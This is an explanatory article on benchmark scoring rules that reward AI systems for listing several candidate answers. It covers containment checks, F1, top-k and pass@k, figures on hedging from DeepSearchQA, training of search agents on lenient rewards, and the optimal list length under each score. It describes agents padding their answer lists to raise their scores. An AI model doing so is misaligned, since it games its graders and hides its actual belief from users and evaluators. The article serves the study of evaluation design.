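# Evaluation scores that reward listing many candidate answers

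## Questions, candidate answers and the scores in common use

A benchmark for AI systems is a collection of questions with known answers and a rule that gives each reply a numerical score. Some of these rules give credit if a correct answer appears anywhere in the reply, and subtract little or nothing for the wrong answers beside it. Under such a rule, an unsure system can score higher by listing several possibilities than by naming only the one it thinks most likely. Padding means adding answers because the score rewards them, not because the question calls for them. How much padding raises a score depends on the rule, and the common rules give different scores to even very simple replies.

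*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web in many steps, gives an example of hedging in which an agent answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra or Sydney", naming both the capital and the most famous city. A containment check, which searches the reply for the string "Canberra", gives it full marks. Exact match, which compares the whole reply with the whole correct answer, gives it zero. F1 gives partial credit for overlap, so the reply earns 1/2 if the grader counts words and 2/3 if it counts cities.

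### Questions and answer lists

A single-answer question has exactly one correct answer, like the question about Australia. A set-answer question asks for every item in a collection. For example, the answer to "List the planets in the Solar System" is all eight planets. A candidate answer is any possible answer that a system gives. An output's answer list contains all its candidate answers, whether or not the system ranks them or attaches probabilities. A reply that names one city is a list of length one.

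Reference answers are the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. Even a single-answer question may have several reference answers, because one answer can have several names. *AmbigQA* (2020), a dataset of ambiguous questions, gives the example of "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". A system that writes both names has given one candidate answer, but a grader that only compares strings will count two.

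### The basic scores

Write $L$ for the answer list and $G$ for the set of correct answers. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the list contains a correct answer. On one question it is

$$\text{hit}(L) = 1 \text{ if } L \cap G \neq \emptyset, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

"Canberra or Sydney" is a hit, and so is a list of every city in Australia. A containment check works out as a hit rate, since the program ignores whatever else the reply contains. Top-$k$ accuracy is the same thing with a cap, for ranked lists:

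$$\text{top-}k(L) = \text{hit}(\text{the first } k \text{ entries of } L).$$

A system that ranks Sydney first, Canberra second and Melbourne third fails at top-1 and passes at top-2.

Precision is the share of listed answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the system listed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$P = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|L|}, \qquad R = \frac{|L \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

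Suppose a system is asked to name the planets and lists all eight plus Pluto. Its precision is 8/9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. If it lists only the four inner planets, its precision is 1, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 2/3. On a question with a single right answer, a list of $m$ answers that includes it has an F1 of $2/(m+1)$, and a list without it scores 0.

Most question-answering benchmarks apply F1 to words instead of answers. The definitions go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark. The grader drops punctuation and articles, treats the reply and the reference as bags of words, computes F1 on the overlap, and keeps the best result over all the reference answers. This matters for hedging, because a word count cannot tell a second candidate from a harmless phrase:

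| Reply | Containment | Exact match | F1 over words | F1 over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Canberra or Sydney | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither exact match nor F1 over words separates the second reply from the third. F1 over answers does, but the answers have to be extracted first. Gupta and colleagues use a language model for part of that work, to judge whether each extracted answer means the same as a reference answer. Their treatment of the two-city reply is a little inconsistent. They count it as a failure and write that F1 on single-answer questions is equivalent to exact match, either 1 or 0. But their formula gives the reply 2/3, so a grader that applied it literally would reward the hedge.

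The remaining score, pass@$k$, is the chance that at least one of $k$ separate attempts is correct. It is standard for programming problems, where hidden tests decide whether an attempt works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimated it by drawing $n$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and working out how often a random choice of $k$ among them would include a success:

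$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With ten attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

### Belief, calibration and a running example

Whether a longer list is worth giving depends on the system's belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes belief in terms of grading. A test-taker does not know which replies the grader will mark correct, and its belief is a probability distribution over the possible marking schemes. A single-answer question has one such scheme per possible answer, so the probabilities of the answers add up to 1.

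Here is the example that the later calculations use. A single-answer question has five possible answers, and the system's belief is:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If the system replies "A", its estimated chance of a hit is 0.40. If it replies "A or B", that chance rises to 0.70, while the expected precision falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. Listing all five answers makes a hit certain, and the hit rate alone never rewards stopping earlier. But a system with no idea, which assigned 0.20 to each answer, could give the same full list, so the list doesn't show the reader which answer the system favours.

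These numbers describe the system's own expectations, which may be wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out correct. In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability } p) = p.$$

*Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates calibration with weather forecasts. When a calibrated model forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. If the question-answering system in the earlier example is calibrated, then across many questions where it assigns these same probabilities, A is right 40% of the time, and either A or B is right 70% of the time.

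A system can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gives 0.20 to each of five answers and each is correct a fifth of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but useless as a guide to which one is right. We also can't assume that a given language model is calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict the next word, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and that tests on such models support this. They do not expect calibration to survive later training, since a model that no longer makes things up has moved away from the probabilities it learned.

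### Why benchmarks adopted lenient scores

These scores were introduced to correct graders that were too strict, not to reward padding. The best-known example comes from image recognition. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Labelling every object in more than a million images was impractical, so the organisers recorded one category per picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple labelled only "strawberry", where a program cannot determine which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let each program return five labels and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched.

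At first the organizers also computed top-1 error and a version that penalized confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error, which became the field's most prominent measure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result to surpass humans on the task, beating a human top-5 error of 5.1%.

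The same ordering is decent evidence that allowing five guesses did not distort the ranking, perhaps unsurprisingly, since every entrant may fill all five slots. It is weaker evidence about the absolute scores. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined pictures where the program's first label missed and one of the other four matched, to see how often the two labels belonged to different objects, the case the rule was meant for. It concluded that top-5 accuracy may overestimate performance and in a sense masks errors on single objects. In those single-object cases, the extra guesses made up for the program's uncertainty about the right label.

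Text benchmarks had a different problem, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. On *SQuAD*, humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when one person's answers were graded against other people's. Most of the mismatches were differences like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, marked its human testers wrong for typing "0" where the reference was "zero". Reference lists also leave out acceptable answers. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) asked questions with many good answers, such as what people usually do before leaving the house for work, and had to collect 100 responses per question, partly so that the grader would recognise different wordings of each answer.

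Exact match is even stricter on language models, because they tend to answer in sentences. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses containment for this reason, since the models it tested rarely output only the short reference answer. It accepts the reference only as a whole word or phrase, so a short answer that appears inside a longer word doesn't count. An answer that lists several candidates, such as "Canberra or Sydney", still passes.

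### How a score reaches the system

A score can encourage padding only if it influences how systems behave, and it does so most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The program often computes one of the scores above. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists search agents whose reward is exact match and others whose reward is F1. *SIGHT* (2026) combines F1 on the answer with a containment check, which adds a bonus of 0.2 if the notes the agent keeps while searching contain the reference answer anywhere. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, warns that a search agent can learn to raise its F1 without answering any better.

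There is some evidence that the choice of score affects replies. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained the same search agent once on exact match and once on F1 over words. During the first 250 steps, before anything went wrong, the F1 agent's answers averaged 2.85 in length, against 2.42 for the exact-match agent. Later the F1 agent increasingly stopped answering, since its reward was zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. Even on F1, it ended up scoring lower than the exact-match agent, at 0.471 against 0.496.

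Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran a similar comparison on a much smaller model and got the opposite ranking. The agents they trained on F1 did better, even on exact match (0.305 against 0.271), and never stopped answering. Their results do agree with the finding about length. The share of replies that contain the reference along with something else, which is the containment score minus the exact-match score, was 6.5% after training on plain F1 and 2.9% after training on exact match. Neither result amounts to padding, though, because a reply can be longer without adding a second candidate, as "Movement of the monsoon trough" is longer than "monsoon trough".

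Choosing between versions of a model can have much the same effect, even without training on the score. If ten versions know the same facts and differ only in how many candidates they tend to list, a developer who picks by hit rate will pick the one with the longest lists. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous replies, before it released Llama 4. Because Chatbot Arena uses votes rather than answer matching, this is evidence that developers select among many versions, but not that such selection favours longer lists.

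Public leaderboards add to this incentive because they affect which models look good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded replies as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the system believes. Their argument compares guessing with abstaining, but it extends to lists wherever the grader passes any reply that contains the reference answer, because the reply with the most candidates is then the most likely to pass.

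In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores can put a cautious model at a disadvantage. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This simple remedy lowered both errors and accuracy for all four models, which gives a developer who watches the leaderboard a reason to leave it out.

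## When several answers are a hedge and when they are what was asked for

The length of an answer list is poor evidence of padding. Eight planets are a complete reply to a request for the planets, while two cities are one too many for a question about a capital. A definition therefore has to mention the question and the score as well as the list. A candidate answer is padding if two conditions hold:

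1. The question does not call for it. Someone who asked the question, and who shared the system's belief about the possible answers, would not want this candidate in the reply.
2. The score explains why it is there. If the score stopped rewarding extra candidates, while the question and the system's belief stayed the same, the system would leave it out.

The first condition depends partly on what the asker needs. Someone asking which foods contain an allergen would want the doubtful ones included, but someone compiling a table of prize winners would not.

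The second condition does not require intent. An agent might find the grading rules in its instructions and work out that a longer list scores higher. But training on a lenient score could also make long lists more common without the system reasoning about scores in a particular reply. The condition depends on what the system would do under a different score, so a single reply is usually not enough to tell whether a candidate is padding.

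### What else an unsure system can reply

Suppose someone asks in which year Brazil won its fourth men's football World Cup. The answer is 1994, and an unsure system has several ways to reply:

| Reply | Candidate answers | Containment check for "1994" |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 1994 | 1 | 1 |
| 1994 or 1998 | 2 | 1 |
| Some time in the 1990s | 1, but coarse | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |

Adding "probably" to a reply that names one year does not make the reply more likely to match the correct answer. *DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that searches with both text and images, includes grading instructions that distinguish hedging words from extra answers. They allow hedging words as long as the reply contains the right answer, but they fail "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as a list of Barack Obama's children because the third name is wrong.

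In practice, verbal hedges give readers little of the information that a padded list hides. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

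Coarse answers are closer to lists. "Some time in the 1990s" gives the reader the same information as a list of every year from 1990 to 1999, yet a containment check gives the list full marks and the decade none. The list is probably padding if the system would have written "the 1990s" under a different score, while the decade isn't padding because it earns no credit under this one.

An ambiguous question can call for several answers, one for each reading. Sadi and colleagues made their questions ambiguous by removing the person or thing each was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A helpful reply would ask which chief, or would attach each answer to a reading, such as Apache if the asker means Geronimo and Lakota if the asker means Sitting Bull. Without those labels, "Apache or Lakota" looks just like a hedge. The models asked for clarification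 or declined to answer on 33.7% of these questions. Of the 471 answers they gave, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

Some evaluations rule out better options than guessing or listing candidate answers. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on when agents should seek clarification, includes a condition whose instructions forbid asking a person for help and do not accept "I cannot answer". An agent that is still unsure after many searches then has little choice but to guess or list several answers.

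Long research reports raise a different problem, because they mention many things that are not candidate answers. A report that brings up Sydney only to explain that it is not the capital still has just one candidate. The grading prompt in *Video-DeepResearch* (2026) instructs a judge model to pass a report that contains the correct answer anywhere, including inside a table. The judge is also instructed to check whether the report is consistent with that answer, which might catch a report that names Canberra and then rejects it, but not whether the report puts forward other answers as well.

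Finally, a system can list too many answers because it failed to filter them. Gupta and colleagues describe a question that asked for botanists whose papers are in the Sherardian Library at Oxford and who had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right botanists but did not properly remove the professors. The resulting list looks padded, but if the system overlooked the condition, or thought the professors met it, it would have kept them under any scoring rule.

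### Pluto, Maine and other hard cases

Gupta and colleagues give Pluto in a list of the planets as an example of hedging, but whether it is one depends on why the system included it. Pluto is a hedge if the system rates it as unlikely to be correct but adds it in case the reference list has nine entries. The system might instead have outdated information that Pluto is a planet, which would make the answer an error. It might also interpret "planets" to include dwarf planets, although it should then have listed Ceres and Eris too.

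Only the third case could be padding, and F1 does not reward it. Adding Pluto lowers F1 from 1 to 16/17 if the reference has eight planets, and leaving it out lowers F1 by the same amount if the reference has nine. If the other eight are certain, adding Pluto therefore raises expected F1 only when the system assigns it a better than even chance of being on the list. Under recall alone, an extra name never lowers the score, so even a small chance of being right is enough to justify adding it. The same nine names are therefore much stronger evidence of padding if the developer trained the system on recall than if the developer trained it on F1.

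Another of their examples is the question "Which US states border Maine?", answered with "New Hampshire and Vermont". Only New Hampshire does, but a system that takes the plural "states" in the question literally will look for a second one. It may then have added Vermont to fit the question's grammar, without any influence from the score.

"Brazil and Italy" is an odder answer to the question of who won the 1994 World Cup. Only one team can win, so the reply is false if taken literally, whereas "Brazil or Italy" would be true but less useful than "Brazil". Gupta and colleagues explain "Brazil and Italy" as avoiding a commitment and "Canberra or Sydney" as an attempt to reduce the risk of error. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offer them as illustrations and did not test them.

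### What DeepSearchQA measured

These examples come from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues published in January 2026. It has the most direct published figures on surplus answers. Its 900 prompts cover 17 fields, some with a single answer and many with a set. One such set is every country that, according to World Bank data for 2023, had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. Reviewers researched each question without seeing the stored answer, then compared the results and resolved disagreements. The team dropped questions that remained ambiguous.

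A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks a reply for each expected item and then lists any "excessive answers". For an answer list $L$ and correct answers $G$, there are four classes of reply:

- fully correct, if $L = G$;
- fully incorrect, if $L$ contains nothing from $G$;
- partially correct, if $L$ contains some of $G$ but not all of it, with or without wrong items;
- correct with extraneous answers, if $L$ contains all of $G$ and at least one other item.

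Gupta and colleagues call the last class the hedging failure mode. Its raw rate is hard to compare between agents, because only an agent that finds every correct item can enter the class. A weak agent will have a low rate however carelessly it lists. Dividing by all the replies that found everything (the fully correct ones plus those with extras) removes this effect:

| Agent | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Share with extras among replies that found everything |
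|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 59.41% | 6.56% | 10% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.24% | 11.74% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.92% | 5.90% | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.78% | 1.89% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and the Gemini agent have about the same adjusted rate, although the raw rates make Haiku look more than five times as disciplined. Haiku's 13% is rough because it rests on about 17 replies out of 132, but the gap between o3 Deep Research and GPT-5 Pro is too large to attribute to chance.

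Even the adjusted figures leave out some surplus answers. An agent that names seven of eight planets and adds five moons counts as partially correct, so its moons do not appear in the last two columns. About 24% of o3 Deep Research's replies were partially correct, twice the share that were complete but included extras.

### Strategy or filtering error

The abstract of the DeepSearchQA paper describes agents that list low-confidence answers to boost recall artificially. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody recorded how confident the agents were in the items they listed. An extra item might be a deliberate hedge, but the agent might equally have missed a condition, as with the botanists, or not noticed that two names refer to the same thing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that grading only the final list makes it difficult to tell correct reasoning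 from a lucky guess.

Records of the agent's steps would help distinguish padding from a filtering error. If an agent looked up Vermont, found that it does not touch Maine and listed it anyway, a filtering error would be a poor explanation. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use such records to sort the reasoning failures of search agents into five types, such as stopping too early or relying on search snippets without opening the page. All five concern how an agent looks for and uses evidence, so the scheme would need another category to count padding, where an agent lists more answers than its evidence supports.

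The definition of padding suggests testing for it more directly by changing the score. A researcher could run the same agents on the same questions twice, and in one run tell them that a single wrong item forfeits all credit. This warning should reduce padding but not ordinary errors. The test would be imperfect, because the warning might also reduce ordinary errors by making agents check their items more carefully. Gupta and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

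Newer results are higher, but they don't include the rate of extra answers. In June 2026, LLM Stats (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, listed an F1 of 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported 0.950 for its model Kimi K3 on the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, where the best agent in January had 0.819. Models with these averages could still be giving many extra answers, since a list of the eight planets plus Pluto has an F1 of 0.94.

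Anthropic also reported only average F1 on DeepSearchQA when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. The search section of its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer includes the benchmark.

OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many firms' models, reran Gupta and colleagues' questions with stricter grading. A reply passes only if it contains every expected item and nothing else. The best combination of model and search engine, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 574 of 745 questions, or 77.0%. OpenRouter does not report how many of the 171 failures had missing items and how many had extras.

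It did vary how much the models could search. With the same search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 42.7% of questions with one search turn, 59.4% with five and 73.6% with 25, so much of the failure comes from too little evidence. We can't tell from this how much came from padding, because more evidence helps an agent find missing items and also leaves it with fewer doubtful ones to include as a hedge.

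### When the reference list is incomplete

All of these figures assume that an item outside the reference list is wrong. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that this assumption almost always fails for broad questions. Their example is whether the virtual singer KAF ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that there was no show, another found a short series, and a later audit found several series with many more episodes. A system that found all of them would have appeared to be making things up.

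The objection is weaker for a question that names its source and year, as the World Bank question does, because the annotators can check the whole table. Elsewhere, an incomplete reference answer penalises the best agents most, since they are most likely to find what the annotators missed. DeepSearchQA grades a perfect reply as "correct with extraneous answers" instead of "fully correct" if it includes a correct item missing from the reference, so some of what it counts as hedging may be better research than the annotators did.

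Wu and colleagues respond with VERITAS, a benchmark that does not need a complete list. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of characters of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, which gives no practical clue to the text. A VERITAS question might ask for the Taylor Swift song from 2012 whose title has a particular hash. A search engine can't look that up, so the agent has to collect the songs and compute the hash of each title until one matches. Writing the question requires knowing only one song, and a match shows beyond dispute that the answer is correct.

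They also work out how much searching this takes. If $k$ targets lie at random among $N$ items, an agent that goes through them one by one will on average reach the last target at position

$$\frac{(N+1)\,k}{k+1}.$$

An agent that checks a list of $N$ items in random order will, on average, find a single target about halfway through. If it can check only $T$ of the items, its chance of finding all $k$ targets is roughly $(T/N)^k$. With 200 songs and time to check 50, that is 25% for one target and about 6% for two.

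The benchmark is hard. Wu and colleagues measured pass@4 for nine models. GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the medium questions, which combine seven separate searches, and 20.0% of the hardest ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.0% and 6.7%, and no other model exceeded 4% on the hardest. In their results, four of the nine models did better on the hard questions than on the medium ones, although they write that every model's success falls with each increase in difficulty.

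VERITAS solves the problem of incomplete references, but its solution means that an agent never has to decide whether to include a doubtful item. The agent can compute a candidate's hash and know for certain whether it is right. The benchmark therefore measures how thoroughly an agent searches, but not whether it would pad an answer with doubtful items, such as Pluto in a list of planets.

### Diagnosis, where the list is the product

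Doctors ask for lists even when there is only one right answer. A differential diagnosis lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first, and helps the doctor decide what to test for. The second and third entries are part of what the doctor asked for. A thirtieth entry might be padding if the score counts a correct answer anywhere in the list and the doctor would never act on that entry.

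In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) measured the top-10 accuracy of a Google model on 302 difficult published cases. The model reached 59.1%, against 33.6% for unassisted clinicians. Clinicians with access to the model reached 51.7%, and those with only search engines and the usual medical resources reached 44.4%.

Top-10 accuracy limits the length of the lists but does not make them equally long. A clinician who lists five diagnoses has half as many chances to be right as a model that lists ten. The clinicians who used the model also produced more comprehensive lists, so some of their improvement may have come from listing more conditions.

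The number of answers can vary widely when no limit is set. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compared two older OpenAI models on 75 hospital cases. GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses per case on average and GPT-4 about 15, close to the average of 17 from the doctors who originally discussed the cases. Scoring the whole list would have given GPT-3.5 about twice as many chances to include the right diagnosis. Within the first three entries, GPT-4 had the right diagnosis in 42% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 24%, though with so few cases the difference could still be due to chance.

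*Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* shows that a long list can hide a model's inability to pick out the right answer. In each of 40 cases, GPT-3.5 gave between 3 and 12 diagnoses, with no apparent pattern in the number, and 17 of its lists included the right one. When the researchers asked it to narrow each list to the most likely diagnosis, it kept the right one in 11 of those 17 cases. Its score fell from 42.5% to 27.5%, although its medical knowledge was the same.

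The simplest control is to ask everyone for the same number of diagnoses. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* did this with 322 radiology quiz cases, asking for the most likely diagnosis and the next two. Differences in list length then can't affect the comparison, but a model that is nearly certain of its first diagnosis still has to supply two more.

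*A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, from January 2026, measured top-1 accuracy on 138 internal medicine cases and also compared the models' lists with differentials drawn up by experts. It found moderate agreement and called for a standard way to score such lists. An expert's list makes the differential a set-answer question, so a grader can deduct points for entries that the expert would not have included. This assumes that the expert thought of every reasonable diagnosis, which Wu and colleagues question.

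## How many answers each score makes it worth listing

Whether an extra answer is worth listing depends on how likely it is to be correct and how much credit is lost by making the list longer. For a question with one correct answer, the best list is determined by the probability the system assigns to each candidate and the credit the score gives, at each list length, when the list contains the correct answer.

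### One correct answer

A list of $n$ answers earns credit $g(n)$ if it contains the correct one and nothing otherwise. This credit is 1 under the hit rate, $1/n$ under precision, and $2/(n+1)$ under F1.

F1 belongs to a family of scores, the F-measures, in which a number $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. F1 has $\beta = 1$, and F2 has $\beta = 2$ and gives recall more weight. Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, studied programs that may name several categories when they are unsure of one. With a single correct category, the F-measure of a list that contains it is

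$$g(n) = \frac{1+\beta^2}{\beta^2+n},$$

which for F2 is $5/(4+n)$.

The expected score of a list is $g(n)$ times the total probability of the answers on it. Since $g(n)$ depends only on the list's length, the best list of $n$ answers is always the $n$ most likely ones. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) uses this to shorten the search. With five possible answers, only five of the 31 possible lists need checking, one of each length.

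Here are those five lists for the earlier example, in which the answers A to E have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05:

| Score | Credit for a correct list of $n$ | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5 |
| F2 | $5/(4+n)$ | 0.40 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 3 |
| F1 | $2/(n+1)$ | 0.40 | 0.467 | 0.425 | 0.380 | 0.333 | 2 |
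| Precision | $1/n$ | 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.238 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Exact match | 1 if $n=1$, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the hit rate, each further answer adds its own probability to the expected score, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct is worth listing. Top-$k$ accuracy counts only the first $k$ answers, but it makes filling all $k$ places worthwhile, even for a system that is 99% sure of its first answer. The incentive remains when the answers are ranked. Reciprocal rank gives $1/r$ when the correct answer is in place $r$, and the entries below it don't lower the score.

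Under precision, by contrast, no list has a higher expected score than the best single guess, because a list's expected precision is the average probability of its answers, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Mortier and colleagues prove that the threshold is a credit of $1/n$ for a list of $n$ answers that includes the correct one. If every longer list earns less than $1/n$, giving one answer is the only optimum, whatever the probabilities. At exactly $1/n$, which is the credit precision gives, a longer list can tie with a single answer. In their example, ten categories out of a hundred have a probability of 0.1 each, and naming one of them has the same expected precision as naming all ten.

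Mortier and colleagues regard this as a defect and call scores below the line practically pointless for judging lists. They are thinking of cases like medical diagnosis, where a doctor would rather see all ten candidates than one picked at random. But a benchmark author who wants only the system's best guess has reason to choose a score on or below the line.

A rubric with flat partial credit can reward long lists more than it appears to. Suppose a grader gives full marks for the correct answer alone and half marks for any longer list that includes it. The expected scores for one to five answers are then 0.40, 0.35, 0.425, 0.475 and 0.50. Adding a second answer lowers the expected score, but listing five answers raises it above that of a single guess.

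Mortier and colleagues give a condition that rules out such late recoveries. If the increase in the reciprocal $1/g(n)$ from each length to the next never shrinks as $n$ grows, the expected score can't recover after its first drop. Under the half-marks rubric the reciprocals are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so the increase shrinks from 1 to 0 and the condition fails. For every F-measure the increases are equal, so the condition holds and a system can add answers one at a time and stop at the first drop.

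### The stopping rule for F-measures

Suppose the list has $n$ answers with a total probability of $S$, and the next likeliest answer has probability $p$. Adding it raises the expected F-measure if

$$\frac{1+\beta^2}{\beta^2+n+1}\,(S+p) \;>\; \frac{1+\beta^2}{\beta^2+n}\,S.$$

Cancelling $1+\beta^2$ and multiplying out gives $(\beta^2+n)(S+p) > (\beta^2+n+1)S$. The term $(\beta^2+n)S$ appears on both sides, and what remains is the rule that del Coz and colleagues derived:

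$$p > \frac{S}{\beta^2+n}.$$

Once an answer fails this test, every later one fails too. If $p$ is at most $S/(\beta^2+n)$, then $S$ is at least $(\beta^2+n)p$. Adding the answer anyway would change the threshold to $(S+p)/(\beta^2+n+1)$, which is at least $p$. The next answer's probability is at most $p$, so it also fails.

Under F1, the threshold for adding a second answer in the example is $0.40/2 = 0.20$, and B is above it at 0.30. The threshold for a third is $0.70/3$, or about 0.23, and C is below it at 0.15. Under F2, the threshold for C is only $0.70/6$, or about 0.12, so C is worth listing. D is not, because it is below the next threshold, which is also about 0.12.

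Under F1, a second answer is worth adding whenever it is more than half as likely as the first. Under F2, it only has to be more than a fifth as likely. If a system has ruled out every answer except Canberra and Sydney, it should name both under F1 unless it is at least two thirds sure of one of them. For example, if it thinks Canberra is the capital with probability 0.65, it gets a higher expected F1 for "Canberra and Sydney" than for "Canberra" alone, provided that the grader counts the answers listed.

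The bar, $S/(1+n)$, is half the expected F1 of the current list, so an answer is worth adding if its probability is more than half that expected F1. The best list is therefore a threshold set, made up of all the answers whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. In the example, that threshold is half of 0.467, or 0.233. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the corresponding result for classifiers that decide whether a label applies to each item in a batch.

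Since F1 never exceeds 1, the probability an answer needs to be worth listing never exceeds one half, and it falls as the system becomes less sure. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information should apply the label to everything to maximize F1. Similarly, if a single-answer question has a thousand equally likely answers, the F1-optimal list includes all of them.

Listing all thousand answers instead of one raises the expected F1 only from 0.001 to 0.002. In general, the total probability of $n$ answers is at most $n$ times that of the most likely one, so the list's expected F1 is at most $2n/(n+1)$ times that of the best single guess, a factor that is always below 2. Under F2, the factor is always below 5. Under the hit rate, there is no fixed limit, and listing all thousand answers raises the expected score from 0.001 to 1.

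In the five-answer example, F1 rises by about seven points, from 0.40 to 0.467, which is enough to reorder systems with close scores. A longer list also never does worse on the hit rate, because the best list always includes the likeliest answer, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* for scores that discount a correct list by its length.

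### The rule with real classifiers

Del Coz and colleagues tested their F1 rule on 14 standard datasets, using probabilities from three kinds of classifier. The gains were largest where the classifier was most uncertain. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, was right 51.3% of the time when it gave one answer on a dataset with three possible contraceptive choices. The rule listed 1.96 of the three choices on average and scored 57.7 on F1. On letter recognition, where the same type of classifier was right 85.8% of the time with one answer, the rule listed 1.19 letters on average and raised the F1 score by half a point.

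They compared this with a more obvious policy, which adds answers until their total probability passes a fixed level. On the letters, that policy listed 2.95 answers on average and its F1 was 71.0, far below that of the single guess. Until the total passes the fixed level, the policy adds the next answer however unlikely it is. If the first answer has probability 0.90 and the target is 0.95, the policy will add answers of probability 0.01 until it reaches the target, although the F1 rule would require the second answer to exceed 0.45.

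### Averaging by question or pooling

These calculations assume that the benchmark computes F1 for each question and then averages the scores. Some evaluations instead add up the correct, wrong and missing answers over all questions and compute one F1 from the totals. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that when F is computed over a whole population of cases, it is optimal to use the same probability threshold for every case. Lipton and colleagues showed that the threshold for F1 is half the overall score.

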